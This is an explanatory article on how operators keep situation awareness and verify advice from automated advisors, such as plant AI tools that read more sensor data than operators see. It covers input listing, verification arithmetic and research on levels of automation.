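# Operator situation awareness when an automated advisor processes more data than the operator

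## The operator, the advisor and the data behind the advice

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from military aviation, but researchers now apply it to anyone who runs a fast or dangerous process from a set of displays, such as power-station control room staff, airline crews and grid dispatchers. These people, called operators, supervise the process and are responsible for the decisions. Some work with an automated advisor, a system that diagnoses faults or recommends actions and leaves the operator to accept or reject its advice. Because an advisor can read far more measurements than a person can, the operator may have to judge advice based on data they have never seen.

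### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the engineer behind the most widely cited account of situation awareness, defined the term formally in 1988. Her account has three levels.

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts. A control-room operator sees that the pressure in a vessel stands at 12 bar and has risen since the last look.
- Comprehension is understanding what the facts mean together. The operator connects the rising pressure with a falling flow of cooling water and realises that the vessel is losing its cooling.
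- Projection is working out what comes next. The operator expects the relief valve to open in about ten minutes unless someone cuts the feed.

An operator normally builds comprehension from perception, and projection from both. An advisor can upset that order by supplying a finished diagnosis ("the cooling pump is failing") or forecast without showing the readings behind it. The operator can then repeat the correct diagnosis to a colleague and still not know which facts would show it to be wrong.

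Critics say that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular, because they attribute the operator's mistake to poor awareness and then treat the mistake as the evidence of poor awareness. This is a reasonable objection to accident reports that use the term as an explanation, but a weaker one to experiments that measure awareness separately from performance. In the freeze-probe method, for instance, the experimenter stops a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation.

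### Supervisors, advisors and controllers

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process from moment to moment while a person sets its targets, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong. In a chemical plant, for example, the operator usually sets a temperature, and a control loop moves the valve to hold it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) identified two general jobs that remain for the person: monitoring that the automation is working correctly, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

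A controller acts on the process, whereas an advisor only recommends an action. Patel (September 2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. The software in that test was a controller. It would have been an advisor if it had worked out the new power level and shown it to an operator to enter by hand. The difference is large in principle, because the operator must accept the advice before it affects the plant. But it can be very small in practice, because an advisor whose recommendations the operator always accepts is effectively a controller with a short delay.

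Human-factors researchers divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. Gathering data: reading the sensors, then filtering and sorting what they deliver.
2. Analysis: inferring the state of the process from the data, or predicting where it is heading.
3. Choice: ranking the possible responses or selecting one.
4. Action: carrying the response out.

A machine can do all, some or none of a stage. A typical advisor does nearly all of the gathering and analysis, proposes a choice, and leaves the action to the operator. The machine's degree of automation, meaning how much of the work it does across all the stages, affects the operator's workload and ability to cope when the machine fails.

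The stages also help trace errors. A drifting sensor corrupts the data gathered. The advisor can also reach a false diagnosis from sound readings, or make a poor choice after a correct diagnosis by putting too much weight on lost production. All these errors reach the operator as a bad recommendation, but each calls for a different check.

### Advice that rests on unseen inputs

In a hypothetical chemical plant, the advisor reads 600 measurements every few seconds, while the operator's main display shows 40. The operator can call up some of the other 560 on secondary screens, but the rest appear on no screen in the control room. Both kinds can be unseen inputs, meaning data the advisor uses that the operator does not see or cannot check in the time available. Even if all 560 were available on screens, looking through them at five seconds each would take about 47 minutes.

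Suppose the advisor recommends cutting the feed by a fifth because a heat exchanger is fouling, but the 40 readings on the main display look normal. The advisor may have caught a fault early from small changes across dozens of measurements, or one of its sensors may have drifted. The main display looks the same in both cases. Accepting every recommendation that is consistent with the display will let many wrong ones through, but rejecting every recommendation it doesn't confirm will lose the early warnings the plant bought the advisor to provide.

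The operator is least able to tell good advice from a malfunction when the advisor relies most on data the operator cannot follow. This is the central problem, because the plant keeps an operator in charge partly to catch the advisor's errors. Limiting the advisor to the 40 displayed readings would make it easy to check, but it would add much less, since its value comes largely from the other data.

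Verification means checking a recommendation against the underlying data before accepting it. The operator can sometimes do this by looking for an effect that the diagnosed fault should have, without retracing the advisor's whole calculation. If a heat exchanger is fouling, for example, the temperature difference across it should have changed, and the operator may be able to confirm that from two readings. Whether a recommendation can be checked this way depends more on the plant and the fault than on the total number of inputs.

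Operators who could check an automated system's advice may still fall short through complacency or automation bias. Complacency is checking the system less than its reliability warrants, so an operator who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing attention sensibly. Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence supports, or using it in place of one's own search. It produces commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, such as cutting the feed because the advisor reports fouling in a heat exchanger that is clean. It also produces omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem, such as a leak, because the automation did not report it. Complacency and automation bias overlap, but an operator who opens every relevant trend, sees that the trends contradict the advisor and defers to it anyway shows automation bias without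 complacency.

Both terms assume that the operator could have checked the advice. It is not useful to call operators complacent for accepting wrong advice based on a measurement that no screen displays, because the designer gave them no way to check it. Most of the controlled experiments on automated advice used operators who could reach all the data if they looked. Applying the results to operators who cannot see all the data is an inference, though often a reasonable one.

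### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about controllers, four decades before the present interest in AI advisors, but her paper is still the clearest statement of how automation affects the person who supervises it. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but can automate only the tasks that the designer knows how to specify, which are the easy and frequent ones. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, often with little support, including rare and difficult interventions in abnormal conditions that nobody could reduce to rules.

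Automation also deprives operators of practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. This manual skill decays without use. A once-expert operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore take over as a novice, unable to tell whether a strange response comes from the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

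Knowledge declines in a similar way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone does not replace experience. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. As they work, they form predictions and partial decisions about the process, which take time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had this time to prepare.

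Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator, and her argument bears most directly on inputs the operator does not see. Where designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, weighs more dimensions and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which results to accept.

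Her remedy has a drawback. If the operator must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that the operator can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. In the invented plant, the advisor could have to use fewer of the 600 measurements, or combine them more simply, and so miss some faults that a system that is harder to follow would catch.

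Part of the argument does not apply to an advisor, because the operator who carries out each recommendation keeps some contact with the plant. Bainbridge doubted that this contact was worth much. She wrote that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who generate the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Her paper also cites studies in which automation helped. Ephrath and Young found that an autopilot improved control in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, though manual control was better for a single loop. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when an autopilot relieved them of the flying.

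The paper argues from process-control experience and other people's experiments, with no measurements of its own, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The claims that operators lose skills they don't use and that they build up a picture of the plant slowly are based on observations of operators. The "impossible task" is closer to a logical argument, and it is too strong as a general claim about advisors, because an operator can sometimes test a conclusion without repeating the reasoning. Bainbridge had in mind a computer with explicit rules, which an engineer could at least inspect afterwards. The argument is stronger for the many current systems that learn their behaviour from data and have no such rules to inspect.

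### What is in use in 2026

Much of the AI now entering nuclear plants processes documents. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer to adopt AI this year and that most accepted. One of the main products is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that NIVA launched in August after a six-month pilot. It answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and searches records of past operating experience. Nuclearn, a competitor, sells tools for searching plant records and preparing regulatory paperwork. According to the magazine, as quoted by Slashdot, both companies'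 language models give their output to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

A document assistant raises a milder form of the problem. It also processes more text than its user can read, but it can cite a page for the user to open, and usually no process is getting out of control while the user checks. The distinction between document assistants and operator advisors may not last. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation from the Electric Power Research Institute, lists decision support among the project's aims, and World Nuclear News reports that a troubleshooting assistant is in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

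Advisors that read live plant data are harder to find in commercial service. The best-described example is PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which monitors a plant in real time, diagnoses faults and explains them to staff through a language model. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* quotes Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at the laboratory, as saying that a plant need not replace everyone who retires if a machine takes on some of the lower-level work. By Bainbridge's argument, this could leave staff knowing the plant less well, because people learn it by doing that work. Slashdot reported that no commercial nuclear plant had adopted PRO-AID as of April 2025.

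Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a test at an Argonne facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, where an AI tool diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault to the operators. The engineers claimed that the result shows the tool can be trusted in complex systems. One correct diagnosis is weak evidence for that, and it doesn't show whether the operators would have noticed a wrong one. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* (Mortenson, Kovesdi and Mohon, 2025) reviews work on explanation, trust and human-AI teams in the industry and finds that research gaps remain.

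The closest example to a commercial deployment is at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Nuclear’s Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, on the blog of the consultancy Verdantix, reports that AI there flagged miscalibrated sensors before they forced costly reductions in power, and that the owner, Constellation, is extending the pilot across its fleet. Finding bad sensors is a narrower job than recommending how to run the reactor. For electricity grids, Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. This is evidence of investment, but not yet of use in a control room.

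## List what the advisor reads and what the operator can check

An operator can check a recommendation only against data they can see, so a designer needs to know which of the advisor's inputs are visible to the operator. The designer needs a separate list of inputs for each type of recommendation, such as cutting the feed because a heat exchanger is fouling, or switching pumps because a bearing is failing. In the invented chemical plant, a single list for the whole advisor would show that the advisor reads 600 measurements and the main display shows 40, but not whether the operator could catch a false report of fouling.

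### Making the list

1. Write down every input the advisor uses for this type of recommendation, including stored records and anything staff type in. Name the physical sensor behind each input, because one sensor can feed several calculated values.
2. Mark the inputs that are necessary to verify the recommendation and those that are merely useful. Add any necessary reading that the advisor does not use.
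3. Sort the inputs into displayed, reachable on request, and unseen. A reading on a secondary screen is reachable only if the operator can open it in the time the decision allows.
4. Add what the operator knows and the advisor does not, such as an odd noise or yesterday's maintenance work.
5. Wherever a necessary input is unseen, display it, find a substitute, or record that the operator cannot verify this type of recommendation.

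The second step takes the most work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, carried it out for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and engineering students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, which stayed open for ten seconds. The researchers used a task analysis to identify which readings were relevant to each fault and which smaller set would confirm it unambiguously. The simplest faults needed two readings, and others needed three or four. For the hardest faults, two readings were consistent with two different diagnoses, so the students also had to make two interventions in the system to tell them apart. The researchers could then measure how much of the necessary set each student opened.

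The simulation had only nine possible malfunctions, all known in advance. In a real plant, the designer has to work out what else could explain the same readings, and the list may lack the readings needed to rule out any explanation the designer misses. Suppose the exchanger cools a hot process stream. Fouling would make the stream leave hotter than it should, but so would a higher inlet temperature, a faster flow, or coolant that was warm or in short supply. The operator needs enough readings to rule out these other causes.

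| Input | Role in verification | Operator's access |
|---|---|---|
| Process stream, inlet temperature | Necessary | Displayed |
| Process stream, outlet temperature | Necessary | Displayed |
| Process stream, flow | Necessary | Displayed |
| Coolant flow | Necessary | On request |
| Coolant inlet temperature | Necessary | Unseen |
| Pressure drop across the exchanger | Useful | On request |
| Temperatures at neighbouring exchangers | Useful | Unseen |
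| Several hundred other measurements | Neither | Mostly unseen |

In this example, the operator cannot tell fouling from warm coolant. Adding the coolant inlet temperature to a screen would let the operator distinguish them, even though the operator still would not see hundreds of the advisor's inputs.

Such short lists are plausible because measurements in a plant depend on one another. In *Data in context*, a review of psychological research for production plants, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) point out that natural laws rule out many combinations of values. A few indicators can therefore be enough if operators know which ones matter in the situation. The review also describes the opposite problem, in which relevant data never reach the operator. For example, the operator of a chocolate-bar packaging machine may need to know about events in the moulding unit upstream, but many plants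 do not pass that information on.

Operators are unlikely to make up for such gaps unaided. Müller and colleagues cite research showing that people focus on what they know and neglect what is missing. The research also shows that people choose information sources largely for their accessibility, even when they rate other sources as better. An operator with four normal-looking readings may not think of the fifth. This is a good reason to mark the fifth reading "unseen" and to tell operators about it in training.

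### Testing whether the display is sufficient

An operator can sometimes work out a quantity that no screen shows. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical test of whether the displayed sensors are enough to work out the quantities a task needs.

Their small example is a robot that moves along a line and carries a camera that can turn. The robot's state is its position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. Each of these four quantities has a sensor, and the designer can display any combination of the sensors. The operator's task is to keep the velocity above a minimum.

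An operator who watches a reading can also see how fast it is changing, and how fast that rate is itself changing. Position therefore gives velocity and acceleration as well. In matrix terms, a row *s* picks out the displayed quantity and a matrix *A* describes how the state evolves, so the operator obtains *s*, *sA*, *sA*² and so on. For the position sensor these are:

- *s* = [1 0 0 0], which is position
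- *sA* = [0 1 0 0], which is velocity
- *sA*² = [0 0 1 0], which is acceleration

The user information index, written Γ(*S*), is the number of independent rows that a set of displayed sensors *S* yields in this way. It is 3 for position alone. The display passes the test if

Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* ∪ *S*task),

where *S*task is the set of sensors that measure what the task needs, in this case velocity. If adding the velocity sensor leaves the index unchanged, the display already determined the velocity.

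| Displayed sensors | Index | Index with velocity added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| Velocity | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | Fail |
| Heading | 1 | 3 | Fail |
| Acceleration and heading | 2 | 3 | Fail |
| Position and heading | 4 | 4 | Pass |

Acceleration fails because the operator would have to add up the changes in speed from a known starting value, and the display doesn't give one. Heading fails because the camera turns independently of the robot's motion. Of the 15 possible sensor combinations, 12 pass.

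The designer can apply the test to an advisor by treating the necessary inputs as the task. For the heat exchanger, the test would show whether the readings available to the operator determine the missing coolant temperature. If they do, the operator may not need another reading, although working out the temperature under time pressure is harder than reading it off a screen.

A pass means only that the information is available in principle. The method needs an accurate linear model of the plant, and it assumes that the operator can work out rates of change and combine them correctly. It also assumes that the automation works as designed, which is what an operator checking an advisor is trying to establish. A failure is more informative because it usually points to a specific missing quantity.

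Vinod and colleagues add a second condition, a minimum index that rises as the operator's trust in the automation falls. At the lowest level of trust, the robot's operator must be able to determine all four quantities, and the smallest display that allows this shows position and heading. This makes sense for an operator who wants more control. For an advisor it could be harmful, because the operators who trust it most would get the least data and are probably the least likely to question an error. The researchers concentrated on low trust and left excessive trust as a possible extension.

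They also applied the method to a standard model of a power grid with 54 generators, in which the operator had to maintain power flow to one substation. In normal operation, a reading from one generator gave no information about the others, so the operator needed every reading directly relevant to the task. With every second generator out of service, the readings did give information about one another, and the operator could do without two of them. So the smallest sufficient display depends on how the plant is running. Computing that display took less than a second for the normal grid but about 100,000 seconds, more than a day, for the grid with half its generators out. A designer would have to do this calculation in advance for each foreseeable configuration.

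### What a partial check is worth

Often the operator can check some of the necessary inputs but not all. As an illustration, suppose 5% of an advisor's recommendations are wrong. The operator checks every recommendation, and the check flags 70% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. Now suppose the operator can no longer see some of the necessary inputs, and the check flags only 35% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 500 are wrong, and the number of these that the check misses rises from 150 to 325.

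| | Check flags 70% of wrong advice | Check flags 35% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, wrong | 350 | 175 |
| Flagged, right | 475 | 475 |
| **Share of flagged advice that is wrong** | **42%** | **27%** |
| Not flagged, wrong | 150 | 325 |
| Not flagged, right | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| **Share of unflagged advice that is wrong** | **1.6%** | **3.5%** |

When the operator agrees with a recommendation after using the better check, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to 1.6%. With the weaker check, it falls only to 3.5%. Disagreement also means less with the weaker check, because nearly three-quarters of the recommendations it flags are right. An operator who accepts everything the check does not flag would follow 325 wrong recommendations with the weaker check, compared with 150 with the better one.

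The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, *d* the share of wrong advice that the check flags and *f* the share of right advice that it flags, then the share of unflagged advice that is wrong is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

A check with *d* equal to *f* is worthless, because the chance of error stays at 5% whether the operator agrees or not.

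The example probably overstates how well the weaker check performs, because it holds false flags at 5%. An operator with less data is also likely to reject more good advice, especially early warnings. If false flags doubled to 10%, only 16% of the flagged recommendations would be wrong. Simulator trials can supply rough values for *d* and *f*, but they need to include wrong recommendations of each type, since a check that works well for a failed pump may be useless for a fouled exchanger.

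### What each side knows

Researchers call it information asymmetry when a person and an AI have different data. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in both directions. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. A driver-assistance system can use laser measurements that the driver cannot see.

Their experiment tested the first direction. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final ones. The AI used each house's address, size and number of rooms. One group had only the same data, and the other also had a photograph of each house. The AI's average error was $163,080. The group without photographs had an average final error of $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone. The group with photographs improved significantly on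 the AI, with an average error of $148,009. Participants clearly improved on the AI only when they had information it lacked, which supports listing the operator's own information in step 4. The evidence is indirect for the control room, where the advisor usually has the extra data.

The second direction is closer to the operator's position. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also used house prices, with 421 participants. They showed people six features of each house but disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values, so people could see the numbers without knowing what they meant. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data to make the two models about equally accurate.

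The model that used the disguised features reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, so advice based on data people couldn't interpret was slightly more useful. The first figure rose to 6.94 when an explanation highlighted where the model added most to what people already knew. The experiment measured average accuracy on a harmless task. It did not test whether people noticed when a disguised feature had caused the model to go wrong, which matters more in a control room.

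Guo and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much an input could improve operators' decisions. They compare two ideal decision makers who both know the statistics of past cases. One sees only the decisions that people made, and the other also sees the input. The difference in their expected scores is the value of the input beyond what people had already used. A plant could estimate this by training one model to predict confirmed faults from operators' past diagnoses, and a second to predict them from the diagnoses and the input together. If the second model does much better, operators are missing useful information in the input, and it is a candidate for the display.

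Serious faults are rare, so most plants would have to use simulator records or minor disturbances. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes two limits of a closely related approach that also apply here. The method covers only recorded signals, and it measures what an ideal decision maker could gain, which is more than real people do. When Guo and colleagues applied their measure to an earlier study of fake videos, an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgements about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, so they missed most of what they could have gained from them.

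Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model why that can happen. They define an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's pieces of evidence that the person already has. If all 40 displayed readings are among the advisor's 600, the coefficient is 40/600, or about 7%. They assume that people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence, and so count the shared part twice. At low overlap, such people still gain from the advice. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse. At high overlap, they never do better with advice than they would by deciding alone or leaving the decision to the AI, whichever is better.

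By this account, the most useful advisor is one whose inputs are mostly unseen by the operator. But the model assumes that the person knows the AI's average accuracy, and it doesn't cover sudden failures that the person must detect, so it is better evidence about the value of advice than about the safety of relying on it. It also treats the pieces of evidence as independent once the true state is known. Plant readings often are not, so the effective overlap is probably well above 7%.

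### Shared sensors

Counting the same evidence twice is most dangerous when the advisor and the operator rely on the same sensor. Suppose the temperature sensor at a heat exchanger's outlet drifts and reads too high. The advisor reports that the exchanger is fouling. The operator checks the outlet temperature, sees that it is high and agrees, but the reading comes from the same faulty sensor, so it doesn't independently confirm the fouling.

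In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both judgements come from the same evidence read in the same way, it stays at 6.5%.

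Shared sensor faults also change the earlier calculation substantially. Suppose that 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations come from such faults, and that the check flags only 5% of these, the same rate at which it flags correct advice. It still flags 70% of the other 300. The check then catches 220 of the 500, or 44%, and 3.0% of the unflagged advice is wrong. This is nearly as bad as the case with unseen inputs, even though the screen may show every necessary reading.

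The input list can reveal this problem if it names physical sensors, as in step 1. At least one necessary check should then use a sensor the advisor does not read. For the exchanger, this could be a separate thermometer in the next vessel downstream, which would show a normal temperature if the outlet sensor had drifted. Two sensors listed separately can still fail together if they share a power supply or if the same technician calibrated both wrongly.

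### Retraining

An advisor that learns from data may rely on different inputs after each retraining, even when its connections to the plant stay the same. Accuracy tests can miss the change. The two house-price models in the experiment by Guo and colleagues had average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, yet one used two features that the other did not have. Amin and colleagues note that overlap changes when an AI gains new sensors or when people change what they look at. They also cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updates to improve an AI's predictions can make the team perform worse because people rely on the AI too much.

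The readings that confirm fouling depend on the exchanger, so they do not change with the software. A new release may change which of these readings the advisor shares with the operator, and which faults the advisor tends to get wrong. With every release, the designer should therefore revise the list and repeat the tests of the operator's check.

It is difficult to find out which inputs a learned advisor relies on. SHAP, a common method, estimates each input's contribution by averaging how much the output changes when that input is left out, over many combinations of the other inputs. When two sensors carry nearly the same information, SHAP may divide the credit between them misleadingly. SHAP is useful for spotting large changes between releases, but the complete list of connected sensors is still needed as a backup.

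### Agents that choose their own data

A fixed list does not work if the advisor chooses which data to fetch for each request. Agents built on language models can work this way. They call software tools, such as a database search, and choose the next call based on the last result, so two identical requests can lead to advice based on different inputs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69 overall and 0.52 for vague requests. Differences in tool choice were associated with failure, while differences in the details were mostly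 harmless.

The models in that study are now old, and mistakes matter less in office tasks. In a plant, an agent could call the right tool every time but get details wrong, such as the name of a sensor or the period of a trend, and so look at the wrong data. For example, a one-hour trend can hide a slow drift that a one-week trend would show.

Agents that search the web vary far more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), a commercial research agent received the same request ten times. In a typical pair of its reports, only about 1% of the sources cited in either appeared in both. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that even the most consistent of three such tools changed about 70% of its references between two identical runs. These figures overstate the problem for a control room, because a plant has a limited number of sensors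 while the web has countless pages on the same subject. But they show that a list made from one run may not describe the next.

In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well research agents find and organise material, scores barely changed between runs when the models received the same material, and varied more when they had to retrieve it themselves. To limit such variation, a designer can require the agent to fetch at least the readings needed for each type of recommendation before it gives advice. The agent may then fetch more, but the software should record every reading and time period it used and attach that record to the recommendation. The operator can then see, for example, that a report of fouling used only the last hour of outlet temperatures.

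## Decide how much of the work the advisor does

Once a designer knows which inputs the operator can check, the next decision is how far the advisor should go before the operator takes over. In the invented chemical plant, software that reads all 600 measurements could help with a fouling heat exchanger in four ways:

- Gather data: put the twelve readings that have changed most on the main display.
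- Diagnose: report that the exchanger is fouling.
- Recommend: advise the operator to cut the feed by a fifth.
- Act unless stopped: announce the cut and make it after 30 seconds unless the operator objects.

The software reads the same measurements in every option, but each option leaves the operator less to work out than the one before, and so less reason to look at the readings. Software that acts unless stopped is strictly a controller rather than an advisor, but it belongs in the comparison because it is the obvious next step once operators accept nearly everything an advisor recommends.

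### The usual recommendation

Much of the research on this choice builds on a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The model gives each of the four stages of work its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate one stage heavily and another lightly. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. THAAD automates gathering, analysis and choice to a relatively high level but leaves a person in control of carrying out the action.

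The 2000 paper suggested automating the work of gathering and analyzing data to a very high level, particularly when the software is highly reliable. For decisions that put safety at risk, it suggested automating the choice only moderately, so that the operator helps weigh the options and makes the final decision.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain why the line falls between analysis and choice. Software that stops at analysis may list possible actions but does not rank them, so the operator still has to evaluate each one. People who receive a ranked list may stop looking for actions that are not on it. The researchers add that software limited to gathering and analysis typically leaves the raw data visible to the operator.

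This last point often doesn't hold when the operator can't see the advisor's inputs. A diagnosis based on 600 readings can hide the raw data as thoroughly as a recommendation does. Gathering shows the operator the readings, while analysis can replace them with a conclusion, so treating the two as equally safe is risky. Experiments with wrong advice support this.

### When the advice is wrong

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) on command decisions. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the decision to the participant. Three other aids ranked the pairings. One showed the whole list in order of priority, another showed the top three, and the third showed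 only the best. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

When the aids were right, they made decisions more accurate, and they helped more the further they narrowed the choice. The ranking aids also made decisions faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranking aids but not with the unranked list. The fall was larger with the aids that were right 80% of the time, probably because people who seldom see errors are less prepared for them. In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that errors did more harm when an aid recommended how to identify a target than when it only reported the target's status.

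Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids with pilots who met icing in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the response to them. The other also recommended a response. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, pilots made considerably more correct decisions with either aid than without one when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

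The diagnosing aid also did some harm, whereas the unranked list in the command experiment did not, probably because the list gave participants facts to weigh while the icing aid gave pilots a conclusion. This is an inference, since the tasks and participants also differed, but it is a good reason not to assume that an advisor is safe because it only diagnoses. The pilots could at least feel that something was wrong, but an operator would have no such warning if the contrary evidence were among the inputs they hadn't seen.

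Whether a recommendation is worth the extra risk depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Suppose operators choose the right response 90% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 50% of the time after a wrong one. If the advisor also recommends a response, these figures become 96% and 20%. The table shows the result for 10,000 decisions when the advisor is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Advisor diagnoses | Advisor recommends |
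|---|---|---|
| Operator errors after correct advice | 950 | 380 |
| Operator errors after wrong advice | 250 | 400 |
| **All operator errors** | **1,200** | **780** |

Recommending prevents 570 errors and causes 150. It is the better choice unless an error after wrong advice costs more than 3.8 times as much as an ordinary one. In general, recommending is better when

*rg* > *c*(1 − *r*)*l*,

where *r* is the share of advice that is right, *g* is the improvement in the operator's accuracy after right advice (6 percentage points here), *l* is the loss after wrong advice (30 points), and *c* is the cost of an error after wrong advice relative to an ordinary error. If all errors cost the same, recommending wins once the advisor is right more than 83% of the time.

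The formula could be too favourable to recommending for two reasons. The command experiment suggests that *l* grows as the advisor becomes more reliable, so a designer who measures it with an unreliable prototype may underestimate it for the finished advisor. And *c* may be large in a plant, because an advisor is more likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, when a mistake can also do more damage.

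### When the advisor stops working

Other experiments tested how well people coped when an aid failed completely and they had to do its work by hand. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which some of them combined 18 studies. Its main result was that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

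Because the studies measured different things, the meta-analysis ranked the aids in each study by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau). A value of 1 means results always rose with automation, −1 means they always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. The table gives the overall values and those for two well-known studies, Endsley and Kiris (1995) and Endsley and Kaber (1999).

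| | Routine performance | Manual performance after a breakdown | Reported workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Not included | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Endsley and Kaber | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All studies with the measure | 0.51 (16 studies) | −0.34 (9) | −0.24 (12) | −0.29 (11) |

Endsley and Kiris found that people with more automation were less aware of the situation and performed worse after a breakdown. They suggested a medium level of automation as the best compromise. In the experiment by Endsley and Kaber, participants had better awareness and a higher workload with more automation, but it made almost no difference after a breakdown. Both experiments gave participants a single task, so competing work does not explain why their results differ.

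Across all the studies, the benefit in routine work is well supported, but the loss of awareness is less certain. Five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain, and the overall result was barely statistically significant in a one-tailed test. The awareness measure combined direct questions about the situation with errors such as following wrong advice, so it does not show how much participants knew about the readings.

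The meta-analysis also covered six studies in which some aids stopped at analysis and others went on to choice. In these studies, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and that with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The support for drawing the line between analysis and choice is weaker than these correlations suggest, because only two of the six studies contributed figures on manual performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments. In one of those two, Manzey and colleagues found that complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of the degree of automation.

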